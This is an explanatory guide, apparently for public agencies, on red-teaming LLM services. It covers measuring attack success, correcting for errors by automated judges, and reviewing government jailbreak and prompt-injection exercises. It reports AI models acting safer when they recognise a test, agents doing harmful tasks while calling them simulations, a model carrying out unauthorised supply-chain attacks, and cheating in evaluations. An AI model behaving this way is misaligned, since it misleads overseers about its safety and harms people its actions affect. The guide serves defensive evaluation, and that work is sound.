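It would be better to test the benefits assistant by running the real lookup code on the copy's invented claimants, because an imitation tool wouldn't contain the matching fault. The copy should have no route to the live claims database or outgoing email. Testers should reset it after every attempt, because a record the agent altered in attempt 12 could otherwise change the result of attempt 13.

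Isolating the test environment from the internet also stops models from looking up solutions, which would distort the results. CAISI examined how models had solved the 40 tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet in three cases, and OpenAI's o3 in one. The department should block outgoing connections unless the test needs them, and log any attempt to connect.

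### What a success rate means

Searching for an attack and measuring how often it works are separate jobs. If a tester rewrites a prompt until it succeeds on the ninth try, a success rate of one in nine reflects her search more than the system's vulnerability. She should settle the wording first, then run it a fixed number of times on cases she didn't use to develop it. CAISI, for example, developed attacks on a random subset of tasks and measured them on the rest.

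Suppose the team makes 400 such attempts on the benefits assistant and 12 succeed, an attack success rate of 3%. Another 400 attempts might easily give 8 successes or 17. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion that works well at low rates, shows how much chance could matter. For an observed rate p in n attempts, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here it runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. It describes the attacks the team ran, and claimants' ordinary conversations may fail much more or less often.

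#### Attempts that resemble each other

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but red-team attempts usually come in groups. Suppose the 400 are really 40 scenarios with ten tries each. A scenario that works once will probably work again, so its tenth try adds less information than a new scenario would. The effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of tries per scenario and ρ is the correlation between tries in the same scenario. With a correlation of 0.3, the 400 attempts are worth about 108 independent ones (400 divided by 3.7), and the interval widens to about 1.1% to 8.2%. The 0.3 is an assumption, and the team should estimate the real figure from its own results. If it can afford more testing, it will usually learn more by writing new scenarios than by repeating the old ones.

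The team should also report how many scenarios failed at least once. Twelve successful attacks could mean that 12 scenarios each failed once, which suggests a weakness spread thinly across the system, or that one scenario failed ten times out of ten and another failed twice. The department could probably fix two scenarios much faster, but until it does, anyone who finds the one that failed all ten times will succeed every time.

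#### Repeated tries

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 3% chance per try, at least one of 20 tries succeeds about 46% of the time. Limiting the number of messages per account would help protect the benefits assistant, unless the attacker can easily open more accounts.

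Real tries aren't fully independent. When CAISI repeated its attacks 25 times, the average success rate over the five tasks rose from 57% to 80%. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to nearly 100%. Some attacks evidently failed on every repeat, so the formula can overstate an attacker's chances when the per-try rate is an average over easy and hard cases.

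#### No failures

A system that passes every attempt in a test may still fail sometimes. After 300 independent attempts without a successful attack, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%, because a system that failed 1% of the time would get through 300 attempts without failing only about one time in 20. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this limit. If the 300 attempts were 30 scenarios of ten tries each, with the same correlation of 0.3, they would provide only as much information as about 81 independent attempts, and the limit would be nearly 4%.

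The report should therefore give the number of attempts and the upper limit instead of announcing that the assistant passed.

#### Comparing two rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many claims about which system is safer rest on attack success rates that nobody can meaningfully compare. Suppose one supplier reports a rate of 2% from single tries, and another reports that 9% of its scenarios failed at least once in ten tries. If the tries are independent, the second supplier's rate is about 0.9% per try, less than half the first's, even though its reported figure is higher. The suppliers may also have used different attacks, failure criteria or judges. A department choosing between two models should run the same attacks on both and have the same people check the verdicts.

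### When the automated judge is wrong

An automated judge can miss a real failure or flag a harmless reply. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless replies it clears. Suppose the judge for the benefits assistant has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, which sounds respectable, and flags 3% of attempts. The corrected rate is

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

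That gives (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%. Of the 12 flagged attempts, about eight would be false alarms. When real failures are rare, a small error rate across hundreds of harmless replies can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends making this correction, reporting a confidence interval, and using human-labelled answers to estimate the judge's accuracy. When failures are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If specificity were 97%, the same 3% would imply no real failures, and at 99% it would imply 2.2%. If the judge clears 196 of 200 replies that people labelled harmless, its estimated specificity is 98%, but the 95% interval runs from about 95% to 99%, too wide to tell these cases apart.

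A judge may mark one model's answers well and another's poorly. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured judges by the formula's denominator, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on those from Gemma 3. These were tests of accuracy, not safety, but the department should still label a new sample whenever the supplier changes the model.

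#### How far judges disagree

Recent measurements give little reason to trust an unchecked judge. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on the same 596 answers. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three general-purpose models caught 65%, 17% and 6%. Adding harmless framing to an otherwise unchanged answer could also reverse their verdicts. All three were small open models with untuned instructions, so a strong current model would probably do better.

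In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that four models gave under attack. The automated judges they tested were often close to chance in accuracy. Judges would probably do better in an ordinary exercise, because the human labels covered only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out most of the easy refusals. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a study of defences over several turns, judges agreed broadly about what counts as a jailbreak but disagreed on many individual answers.

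The joint exercise on agents found similar problems. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. A department that checks its judge only in English could therefore miss failures that affect claimants writing in other languages.

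Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. A judge with 98% specificity has about a 33% chance of flagging at least one of 20 harmless replies. Schwinn and colleagues found that attacks that generate many candidates can have inflated success rates for this reason. They recommend collecting several flagged answers before concluding that an attack works.

Gao suggests a simpler correction: multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also consider failures. The result can be far too high if failures are much more common in the labelled set than in the real test. About 45% of Gao's answers were harmful. On such a set, the judge in the benefits example would have a precision of about 97%, so the correction would only lower the reported 3% to 2.9%. Its precision on the actual test is about a third, which would lower the rate to about 1%.

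If there are 400 attempts, people should read them all, which would take about 20 hours at three minutes each. An automated judge is worth using when there are thousands of attempts. People should then read every attempt it flags and a random sample of the others in each language, without seeing the judge's verdicts first.

### Known attacks and new ones

These calculations cover only the attacks the team tried. A confidence interval accounts for chance in sampling known attacks, but an attacker may use one outside the sample. A low success rate on published attacks may also mean only that the supplier trained the model on them.

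Attacks developed for a specific model can succeed far more often than existing ones. When CAISI tested an agent running on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and its UK counterpart then developed attacks for that model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. A department that had run only the existing attacks would have badly underestimated the risk. The model is now old, so neither figure should be used to predict how a current one will perform.

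Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, which someone looking for a former partner's claim probably doesn't have. That is a reason to consider which attackers are likely, but a weak reason to skip adaptive testing, because one capable attacker can publish a method that others can copy. GAO's *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025) notes that people keep finding new ways to manipulate these systems, and that no AI system can be fully secured.

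The department should set aside part of the exercise for new attacks by testers who know exactly which defences the benefits assistant has, and report those results separately from the results for the stored collection. The team can say that 3% of the attacks in the stored collection succeeded on the test date, but this doesn't show that the assistant resists 97% of attacks in general.

### Models that recognise a test

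A model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. A red-team prompt can be unlike anything a claimant would write, and a simulated tool may respond in ways a real one wouldn't. If the model is more careful in those conditions, the measured failure rate will be lower than the rate in real use.

Evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which models that recognised a test refused more harmful requests or took fewer covert actions, and one in which recognition had little effect on open-weight models. The effect may also depend on what kind of test the model infers it is facing. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that different kinds of recognition have different consequences, so evaluators should report them separately instead of giving one overall rate.

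A system that recognises a test could also look less safe than it is. In the joint exercise, some agents carried out harmful tasks while saying that they were in a simulation and that nobody should do such things in reality. They might have refused a real request, but a department couldn't safely assume so.

Testers can search the model's replies and any available reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, and record any they find. They can't rely on this alone. The same review describes models that scored as safer on benchmarks after training on documents about how evaluations work, but never mentioned that they were being tested.

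Realistic tests are therefore the better protection. For the benefits assistant, testers should use the live system prompt, plausible names and messages that resemble those of real claimants, including the spelling mistakes and irrelevant details. They could also run some scenarios in both obviously artificial and realistic forms. If the assistant fails 1% of the artificial versions and 4% of the realistic ones, the department should base its decision on the 4% figure.

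## What government-run exercises have found

Government exercises have repeatedly shown that testers can make LLMs fail, but they have seldom shown how often failures occur. The best-known ones were designed to find failures, and the full results of one were never made public. Most tested companies' models and products, so a department can learn a good deal from them about testing methods but much less about how its own system will behave.

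### The public exercises of 2024

In late 2024, US and Singaporean agencies sponsored three exercises in which outsiders attacked companies' models. Humane Intelligence, a US nonprofit that brings together people who evaluate AI, helped run all three. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe the exercises in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* and recommend the method to other governments. They argue that a company's own testers tend to look for harms the company has already listed, come from similar backgrounds, and may know too much about the system to approach it as an outsider would.

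A large and varied group of residents could plausibly find more problems than a few experts would, but the paper gives almost no results, so it can't show that they did. Several of its authors work for Humane Intelligence and one works for the Singaporean agency, so they are partly judging their own exercises.

#### The ARIA pilot

NIST's pilot of its Assessing the Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme ran online in September and October 2024. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol, and 457 people did. The organisers invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as engineers. The format was a capture-the-flag contest, borrowed from computer security, in which participants compete to reach set targets. They tried to produce as many rule-breaking outputs as possible from three LLMs, in three scenarios:

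- getting a meal planner to give harmful advice about food
- getting a travel adviser to make factual errors or plan nonsensical trips
- getting a film and television guide to reveal spoilers

These scenarios test for failures that also matter in government systems. The travel adviser's errors resemble the benefits assistant's wrong income limits, and a guide that gives away an ending has revealed information it was instructed to withhold. A department could use harmless scenarios like these to let members of the public attack a test system without putting anyone's records at risk.

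Kennedy and colleagues don't report how often each model failed. Even if they had, a high total might come from one weakness that many contestants found, because a contest that rewards the number of failures encourages people to repeat whatever works.

#### The exercise at CAMLIS

The pilot also served as a qualifying round for a second exercise, held in October 2024 at the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS) in Arlington, Virginia. Organisers chose testers from the pilot's 30 highest scorers, though The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* puts the number of testers at around 40.

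Four owners of AI models had applied to have their products tested. The targets were office software that used generative AI for tasks such as making video from text and answering questions about documents through RAG. Two teams of testers tried to cause failures in six categories of risk. They also judged whether NIST's risk profile for generative AI (AI 600-1) was a useful guide to red-teaming.

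The Decoder reports that the testers found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards. They wrote up their attacks, but a participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), says that the report never appeared. The participant notes that this was January 2025, the month President Trump took office, but doesn't state a conclusion. The Decoder says political pressure was the reported reason. The timing makes that plausible but doesn't prove it.

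The figure of 139 is of little use without the report, because outsiders can't tell how many attempts the testers made, how serious the failures were, or whether one product accounted for most of them. An agency that had bought one of the four products couldn't find out whether it had reason to worry. Agencies also didn't get the testers' assessment of AI 600-1, which would have been safe to publish even if the attacks were not.

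#### Singapore's multilingual challenge

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) sponsored the third exercise in late 2024. Testers, some in person and others online, looked for cultural and linguistic bias in LLMs across nine Asia-Pacific countries and languages. Partner institutes developed a method for finding harms that depend on local context and designed it so other countries could reuse it.

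Local testers are important for catching this kind of failure. An outsider may not know that a surname signals a particular religion or caste, and would see nothing wrong with a reply that treats someone with that surname with suspicion. A department that serves several language communities has the same problem. It could copy Singapore's approach by asking people from each community to write the matched conversations for its tests of unequal treatment.

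Kennedy and colleagues give no failure rates for Singapore's exercise either. They report that it supplied data for new benchmarks and identified areas for further work, which Singapore's government was pursuing.

### What has changed since 2024

The models from 2024 are too old for their results to guide a purchase. Specialists at national institutes now do much of the published government testing, often on agents, and sometimes report rates for named systems. In 2025, for example, CAISI compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. According to GovConExec, the DeepSeek models complied with 94% of malicious jailbreak prompts and the American models with 8%. Agents running on DeepSeek were also 12 times as likely to be hijacked into following an attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

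CAISI also tested ChatGPT Agent that year, as part of its agreement with OpenAI. Early access helped its staff understand how the product was built before they attacked the released version. They found two vulnerabilities that a brief test using only chat prompts would probably have missed. According to OpenAI, these could have let a sophisticated attacker bypass the security protections and take remote control of the computer the agent was using.

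A September 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services that other people rely on. In 2024 the testers mostly looked for things a hostile user could get a model to write. A department whose assistant uses tools now also has to test for harmful actions the assistant might take while carrying out an ordinary request.

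AISI has also begun red-teaming the monitors that AI companies use internally. It found cheating, which can distort scores, in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as ordinary customers and got information for planning a violent attack from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four were commercial products, not government systems. Senator Maggie Hassan had requested the review. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) is dated October 16 but became public on November 18.

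#### How GAO ran the tests

GAO randomly assigned the four most-used platforms as of April 2026 to two scenarios, with two platforms in each. One scenario was a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other was an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO labels the platforms A to D without revealing which is which, so readers can't use the report to rank the companies.

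*AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, by the commentator Brinsa (2026), gives the fullest account of the prompting. The investigators created personas with limited knowledge of AI and began with prepared prompts from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies. Those prompts failed on all four platforms. The investigators then improvised each message in response to the last reply and bypassed the safeguards with common techniques. They later paid for three of the services to get higher usage limits.

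GAO decided in advance to end each test when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it. Each of the four tests took less than 12 hours.

Investigators then checked the plans by consulting a bomb squad commander and an expert from an association of electric companies, visiting suggested sites, and looking into whether buying the materials would trigger any reporting requirement. They did not build a device, and safety concerns and limited time kept them from verifying every step. Some details were wrong, including roads that one plan put in the wrong place and high walls, overlooked by another, that would have hidden the targets, according to Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. GAO still judged that a person could probably have carried out plans made with the information.

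#### How much the tests prove

The checking makes this better evidence than most jailbreak studies, which usually judge only whether a reply looks harmful. GAO showed that a patient user with no special access could get past the safeguards of all four products as they stood that spring.

The tests are weak evidence of how often this would happen. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators ran the experiment once on each platform. Four successes out of four are statistically compatible with a true rate of not much more than half. GAO has not published its bypass techniques, and it redacted specific results to prevent misuse. That is sensible, but it means other researchers can't repeat the tests.

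According to GAO's summary, the information wasn't new, but the platforms assembled it in hours instead of the weeks or months it would otherwise take. The claim about time is weaker because all four tests used AI platforms, so they can't show how long the same investigators would have needed with search engines and libraries.

A study by a non-government group in November and December 2025 has the opposite strengths. The group simulated users who were planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings, and published rates by company. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that chatbots gave actionable help in about 75% of responses and that Perplexity did so every time. Claude did much better than average, discouraging violence in 76% of cases, yet it was also one of the four platforms whose safeguards GAO's investigators bypassed a few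 months later. The two studies used different prompts and probably different model versions, but a department shouldn't assume that a good average protects it against someone who keeps trying.

#### What the companies replied

Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It said it took the finding seriously but could not verify it, although ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with companies that asked. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. All four companies told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests.

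According to Brinsa's account of OpenAI's letter, the company reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. That figure may well be accurate, but GAO was judging whether the information from the whole test would help an attacker, who doesn't need most of the replies to be harmful. A failure rate could be similarly misleading for the benefits assistant. If it refuses 99 requests for a stranger's address and answers the hundredth, its failure rate is 1%, but it has still disclosed the address.

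The safeguards worked in part. Every platform refused requests, removed material or suspended an account at some point, but some of these actions came too late. One company suspended the covert account after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO couldn't tell whether a safeguard or an error had caused the deletions. The companies should be able to determine the cause from their own logs, and a department investigating a complaint would want its supplier to be able to do the same.

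These results don't transfer directly to a government service built on one of the same models. The benefits assistant has its own system prompt and filters, which may block more. But a public chat page that people use without signing in can't suspend a user's account, as the consumer products can.

Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, plans to devote one of its first hearings to AI risks. Brinsa objects that the companies' promises are no substitute for rerunning the tests. He is right, and GAO could rerun them on current models with the same stopping rule, without publishing its methods.

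### Tests of systems that governments use

None of these exercises attacked a system that a government had deployed. The General Services Administration (GSA) came closer in 2025, when it developed a red-teaming method for models that agencies might use. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop that the method combined performance measures with standards for evaluating harm. The agency studied how well models from companies such as xAI and Anthropic withstood attacks and whether they would spread hate speech. It also set up a safety team and a process for approving "families" of models.

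Central testing like this saves agencies from repeating the same work. But if an approval covers a whole model family, each agency still has to check the version it receives.

The UK's AI Playbook describes the red-teaming of GOV.UK Chat, which is much more like the benefits assistant than consumer chatbots are. A department planning a similar service should ask the testers for their scenarios and results, which would probably be more useful than all the tests of consumer chatbots.

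Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher at the AI Now Institute, said that independent assessment of suppliers' claims has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems, and that the US Defense Department's current projects with frontier AI companies badly need it. AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* quotes her example of Grok, which praised Adolf Hitler after a change to its system prompt. A test of the model alone, or of the product a week earlier, could easily have missed this behaviour.

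Departments could publish how many attempts testers made, how many succeeded in each class of failure, and the date of each fix, without disclosing attacks that work on a live service.

The table compares the exercises for which there is some account of what followed.

| Exercise | Target | Testers | Public results | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA pilot, 2024 | Three LLMs in everyday scenarios | 457 enrolled US residents | No rates in the paper by Kennedy and colleagues | High scorers qualified for CAMLIS |
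| CAMLIS, 2024 | Products from four model owners | 30 to 40 selected testers | 139 new attacks, according to The Decoder | Testers' report never appeared |
| Singapore, 2024 | LLMs in nine countries and languages | Participants in person and online | No rates in the paper by Kennedy and colleagues | Data for new benchmarks |
| CAISI, 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | Institute specialists | Two new vulnerabilities | OpenAI fixed both within one business day |
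| GAO, 2026 | Four consumer chatbots | Investigators posing as customers | Information for an attack from all four, one test each | Companies reported improvements; Senate hearing planned |

### The case against red-teaming

Critics object that red-teaming is vaguely defined, that it tests models but not the organisations around them, and that it can reassure people without making anything safer. The exercises above give each objection some support.

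Majumdar and colleagues point out that AI red-teaming has no agreed scope, structure or criteria. Contestants hunting for spoilers, investigators with false identities and specialists studying an agent's architecture were doing very different work, so a contract that asks only for "red-teaming" lets the supplier choose the cheapest kind. The department should specify the target, the failure criteria, the number of attempts and the testers' access.

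Agreeing on a definition wouldn't settle who decides what counts as a failure. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events, examines whose interests these exercises protect and whether they secure the public or use it as a resource. In the ARIA pilot, 457 people could look for failures, but ARIA had already defined the scenarios. If a department asked claimants to help write its list of failures, they might add some that officials hadn't considered, such as a correct reply worded as if the person asking were a suspect.

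Majumdar and colleagues say that red-teaming is merely a performance unless someone tracks the findings, ranks them by risk, makes repairs, and checks that the repairs haven't caused new problems. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent meets this standard best, since OpenAI repaired both faults almost at once. The CAMLIS exercise does worst from the public's point of view, because nobody outside can check whether the owners of the four products fixed everything the testers found. Any of those owners could still truthfully advertise that its product had been through a government red-teaming exercise.

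#### The reply that it finds what benchmarks miss

Defenders of red-teaming reply that people who adapt their attacks find failures that fixed tests miss. CAISI makes this case in a post about a red-teaming competition whose results it helped analyse for the security company Gray Swan. It argues that benchmarks made of known attacks become less informative as models get better at resisting them, while a competition shows what dedicated attackers can still do.

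GAO's tests are strong evidence for this. All four platforms passed the prepared prompts, which worked much like a small benchmark, but the same investigators then bypassed the safeguards on all four by improvising. An evaluator who had stopped after the prepared prompts would have reported that the safeguards held. CAISI's low figure for American models, 8%, also came from a set of jailbreak prompts, and it would have poorly predicted what GAO's investigators could do in 12 hours.

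The 2024 exercises add less support. The Decoder reported that the 139 attacks from CAMLIS were new, but without the report nobody can tell whether a good benchmark would have caught the same weaknesses. Singapore's exercise suggests that the two methods work better together. Failures that people found there became material for benchmarks, which can then check with little effort whether the same faults return.

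So the reply is right about finding faults. A department that can run only a benchmark should expect to miss some failures that a persistent person would find. But the reply doesn't answer the objection about reassurance, because finding a fault doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it.

#### Testing the organisation

The reply also does not address the complaint that red-teaming tests models more than organisations. Majumdar and colleagues want red-teaming to cover seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement, and to involve legal, management and policy staff alongside engineers. Most of the exercises above began after the product was built, and none examined whether it was needed.

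The criticism isn't entirely fair to CAMLIS or AISI. CAMLIS also set out to assess each provider's approach to security, and AISI's work on internal monitors tests part of how a company supervises its models. GAO also tested the companies' response, though unintentionally, when the suspension and the deletions came after its investigators had obtained what they wanted.

A department can test how it handles incident reports for much less than a red team costs. A tester could tell the ordinary help desk about an invented data leak from the benefits assistant and time how long the report takes to reach someone with the authority to act on it.

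## Deciding whether to deploy, fix or stop

Steps 11 to 15 of the Japanese guide cover the work between receiving a red team's list of failures and deciding whether the public may still use the system. In step 11, the attack planner analyses the results and asks the departments concerned what conditions each attack needed and what damage it could do. The planner writes a results report in step 12, and the system's manager uses it in step 13 to write a final report on what the findings mean for the service. The last steps are an improvement plan and a follow-up.

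### Two reports with different authors

For each successful attack, the results report gives the messages and replies, the reason the team counted it as a success, and whether the people running the system noticed. The team should include this last item because a leak that triggers an alert within a minute is less dangerous than one that nobody sees. The results report is limited to facts, which the manager and other departments check for errors. Judgements about the effect on the organisation go in the final report.

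The Japan AI Safety Institute has good reason to separate recording failures from rating their severity, because an argument about how much a failure matters can easily become an argument about whether it happened. But this leaves the manager, who has a launch date to meet, to write the final report for senior officials. Under the institute's guide, that report goes to them only "if necessary". A department should always send it, attach the planner's report unedited, and let the planner object in writing to any severity rating.

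### Rating severity

The team can now revise the scores from the planning stage, which were partly guesses. If testers used a published prompt to get the dummy phone number through to another user in an afternoon, the feasibility score for the hidden-instruction attack rises from 2 to 3.

The score must also account for failures that people encounter by accident, which the Japanese matrix doesn't cover separately. A simple method is to rate three things from 1 to 3: the harm to one person, the ease of an attack, and the number of people who will encounter the failure by accident. The score is the harm rating plus the higher of the other two.

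Under the institute's example criteria, a medium finding can wait until the organisation next replaces the system, and a low one needs no action. That is too lenient for a severe harm that is difficult to cause, a combination that scores 4 in total. For example, a woman hiding from a violent former partner is in just as much danger if he needed expert help to get her address. Any finding with a harm score of 3 should be fixed before launch, or a named senior official should accept it.

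### Setting thresholds before the test

Whether a chatbot meets a pass mark can depend on how an agency calculates accuracy. New York City's technology office said the city's MyCity chatbot, which answered questions from business owners, was more than 95% accurate. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), the office had divided by the number of prompts recorded. When the auditors divided by the number of questions asked, they got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. With a pass mark of 90%, the chatbot would have passed on the office's figures but sometimes failed on the auditors'.

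The office and the auditors also disagreed about how to measure complaints. Of the 70 users who rated an answer in July and August, 50 (71%) were unhappy. The office preferred to count negative ratings as a share of all responses, about 2.25%. The auditors objected that users who leave no rating may not be satisfied. They were right, but 71% is also a poor estimate for all users, since annoyed people are probably more likely to leave a rating.

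Before testing starts, the department should write down what counts as a failure, what total the failure rate is calculated from, how refusals are counted and how many attempts the team will make. For the benefits assistant, it might allow unsupported claims in up to 2% of replies, as the UK operating model does at R3, but no disclosure of another person's record. A limit of zero needs a minimum number of attempts, because otherwise the easiest way to pass is to test less. Officials may have good reason to change a threshold later, but they should record the old figure and who changed it.

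### Where to fix a failure

Most failures can be fixed in more than one place. The table compares the options for a department that buys its model from a supplier.

| Place | Speed | Strength | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the system prompt | Minutes to hours | Weak, because the model may not follow them | The model may refuse related questions that are legitimate |
| Filters | Hours to days | Moderate against known wording, weaker against new wording | Some harmless messages are blocked |
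| Document store | Hours for one page, weeks for a full review | Strong against outdated text, useless against a faulty tool | Removing a page may leave questions unanswered |
| Tool permissions | Same day to switch a tool off, days or weeks to redesign it | Strong, because ordinary code enforces the limit whatever the model writes | Users lose a function or have an extra step |
| Human review | Weeks to recruit and train staff | Depends on the reviewers' time and knowledge | Delay and cost |
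| The model | Weeks or months, mostly under the supplier's control | Hard to predict for a particular fault | Other behaviour changes, so the team must repeat earlier tests |

The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends combining emergency, provisional and fundamental measures, and including measures that detect or respond to attacks as well as those that prevent them. It warns that filters and similar defences can handle some variation in wording but are not guaranteed to stop an attack.

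In a large service, filters can wrongly block many replies and human review can take many hours of staff time. A filter that wrongly blocked 1% of the benefits assistant's replies would block about 3,200 a day. Sending 2% of conversations to staff would mean 800 reviews a day, or about 67 hours of work at five minutes each.

Restrictions can also make a service less useful without making it accurate. MyCity told users it had no information on trash collection, business licences and cash assistance, all of which it was supposed to cover. The New York City Comptroller reported that, in a sample of 48 questions it should have answered, MyCity failed to answer 23 about government services.

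Correcting the documents can improve answers without this problem. *Brittany Prefecture*, a supplier's account of a French pilot, reports that the share of reliable answers rose from 70% in internal tests to 92% in public use, after repeated changes to the knowledge base. The changes may not explain the whole rise, because the supplier has an interest in the result and the public may have asked easier questions than the staff did.

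### Retesting with old and new attacks

After a repair, the testers replay the recorded attacks, repeating each one enough times that a clean result is unlikely to be luck. But the replay covers only attacks the developers have already seen. If they added an instruction about the exact phrases in the report, those phrases may stop working while a paraphrase still succeeds. The retest therefore also needs new attacks on the same weakness, preferably from a tester who knows what the repair was but did not help design it. It should include ordinary questions too, to check whether the repair has caused new refusals.

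Alaska's court system built a chatbot to explain probate, the legal process of transferring a dead person's property. To test it, the team wrote 91 questions, recorded and assessed each answer, and had the developer refine the system over several rounds (Court Leader's Advantage, *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode*, 2026). Assessing all 91 by hand took too long, so the team cut the list to 16, including some that the chatbot had previously got wrong (NBC News, *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly*, 2026).

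Sixteen known questions are a reasonable quick check after an update but weak grounds for a launch. Even if the team had drawn them at random, 16 correct answers would be compatible with an error rate of about 17%. Small changes in wording can also affect the answers. The New York auditors got a useful answer about summer camps from MyCity only after reordering the words of their question, and typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the response.

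The Japanese process does not ensure that repairs are tested. The institute has the red team disband once management approves the improvement plan, possibly before anyone has made the repairs, and recommends further red-teaming only if necessary. The department should keep the testers under contract until they have retested every serious finding.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

Some risk will remain after the repairs, and one named person should accept it. In the United States, Vought requires agency policies to let agency heads delegate risk acceptance to appropriate officials, so this person need not be very senior. For the benefits assistant, the best choice is probably the head of the housing support service, who answers to claimants for any harm and can switch the assistant off. The project manager has too much at stake in the launch date, and the supplier doesn't answer to claimants.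 The red team should only advise, because weighing risks against the service's benefits isn't its job.

Different officials can reach opposite decisions about the same product. Under the Biden administration, the Pentagon's AI office declined to use xAI's Grok, partly because its guardrails were weak and xAI had done too little red-teaming, according to people quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). By early 2026 a Pentagon spokesman was looking forward to deploying it. Grok had changed in the meantime, so the reversal may have been justified, but the public would need to know the reasons to judge.

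The decision record should also state which configuration the official approved. After GSA tested Grok 3 and Grok 4, its data office decided that Grok 4 could be used within the safety team's guidelines, an official said in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* (2025). A later GSA report described "unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", and the agency kept Grok off its own testing platform largely for safety reasons, according to The Wall Street Journal. Both findings could be correct if the safeguards differed, but a record marked only "approved" would not show that difference.

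For the benefits assistant, the record would contain:

- the versions and settings tested, and anything the team did not test
- the thresholds, with the date of each and any later change
- each serious finding, its repair, and the retest result with the number of attempts
- the remaining risk, as a number of affected people where possible
- objections from the red team or the independent reviewer
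- the decision, its conditions, the signature and the date the acceptance expires

The official can approve the whole system, approve it without one of its functions, postpone it or end the project. Approving part of it is often the most sensible choice, because a fault in one function needn't stop claimants from using the rest to read about the benefit rules.

### Waivers and withdrawn services

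A US agency that can't sufficiently reduce the risk of a high-impact use must stop using the AI, although its Chief AI Officer can waive particular requirements. Agencies seem to have made little use of waivers so far. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* covers the April 2026 deadline for the minimum practices and details only one waiver, which excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The Energy Department did not even class that tool as high-impact.

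The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short of the requirements. Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage. The Energy Department reclassified two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as no longer high-impact, including Microsoft's Copilot office assistant. That class may well be right for an office assistant, but reclassifying is also an easy way to avoid the requirements. None of these accounts shows that a red-team finding ended a use.

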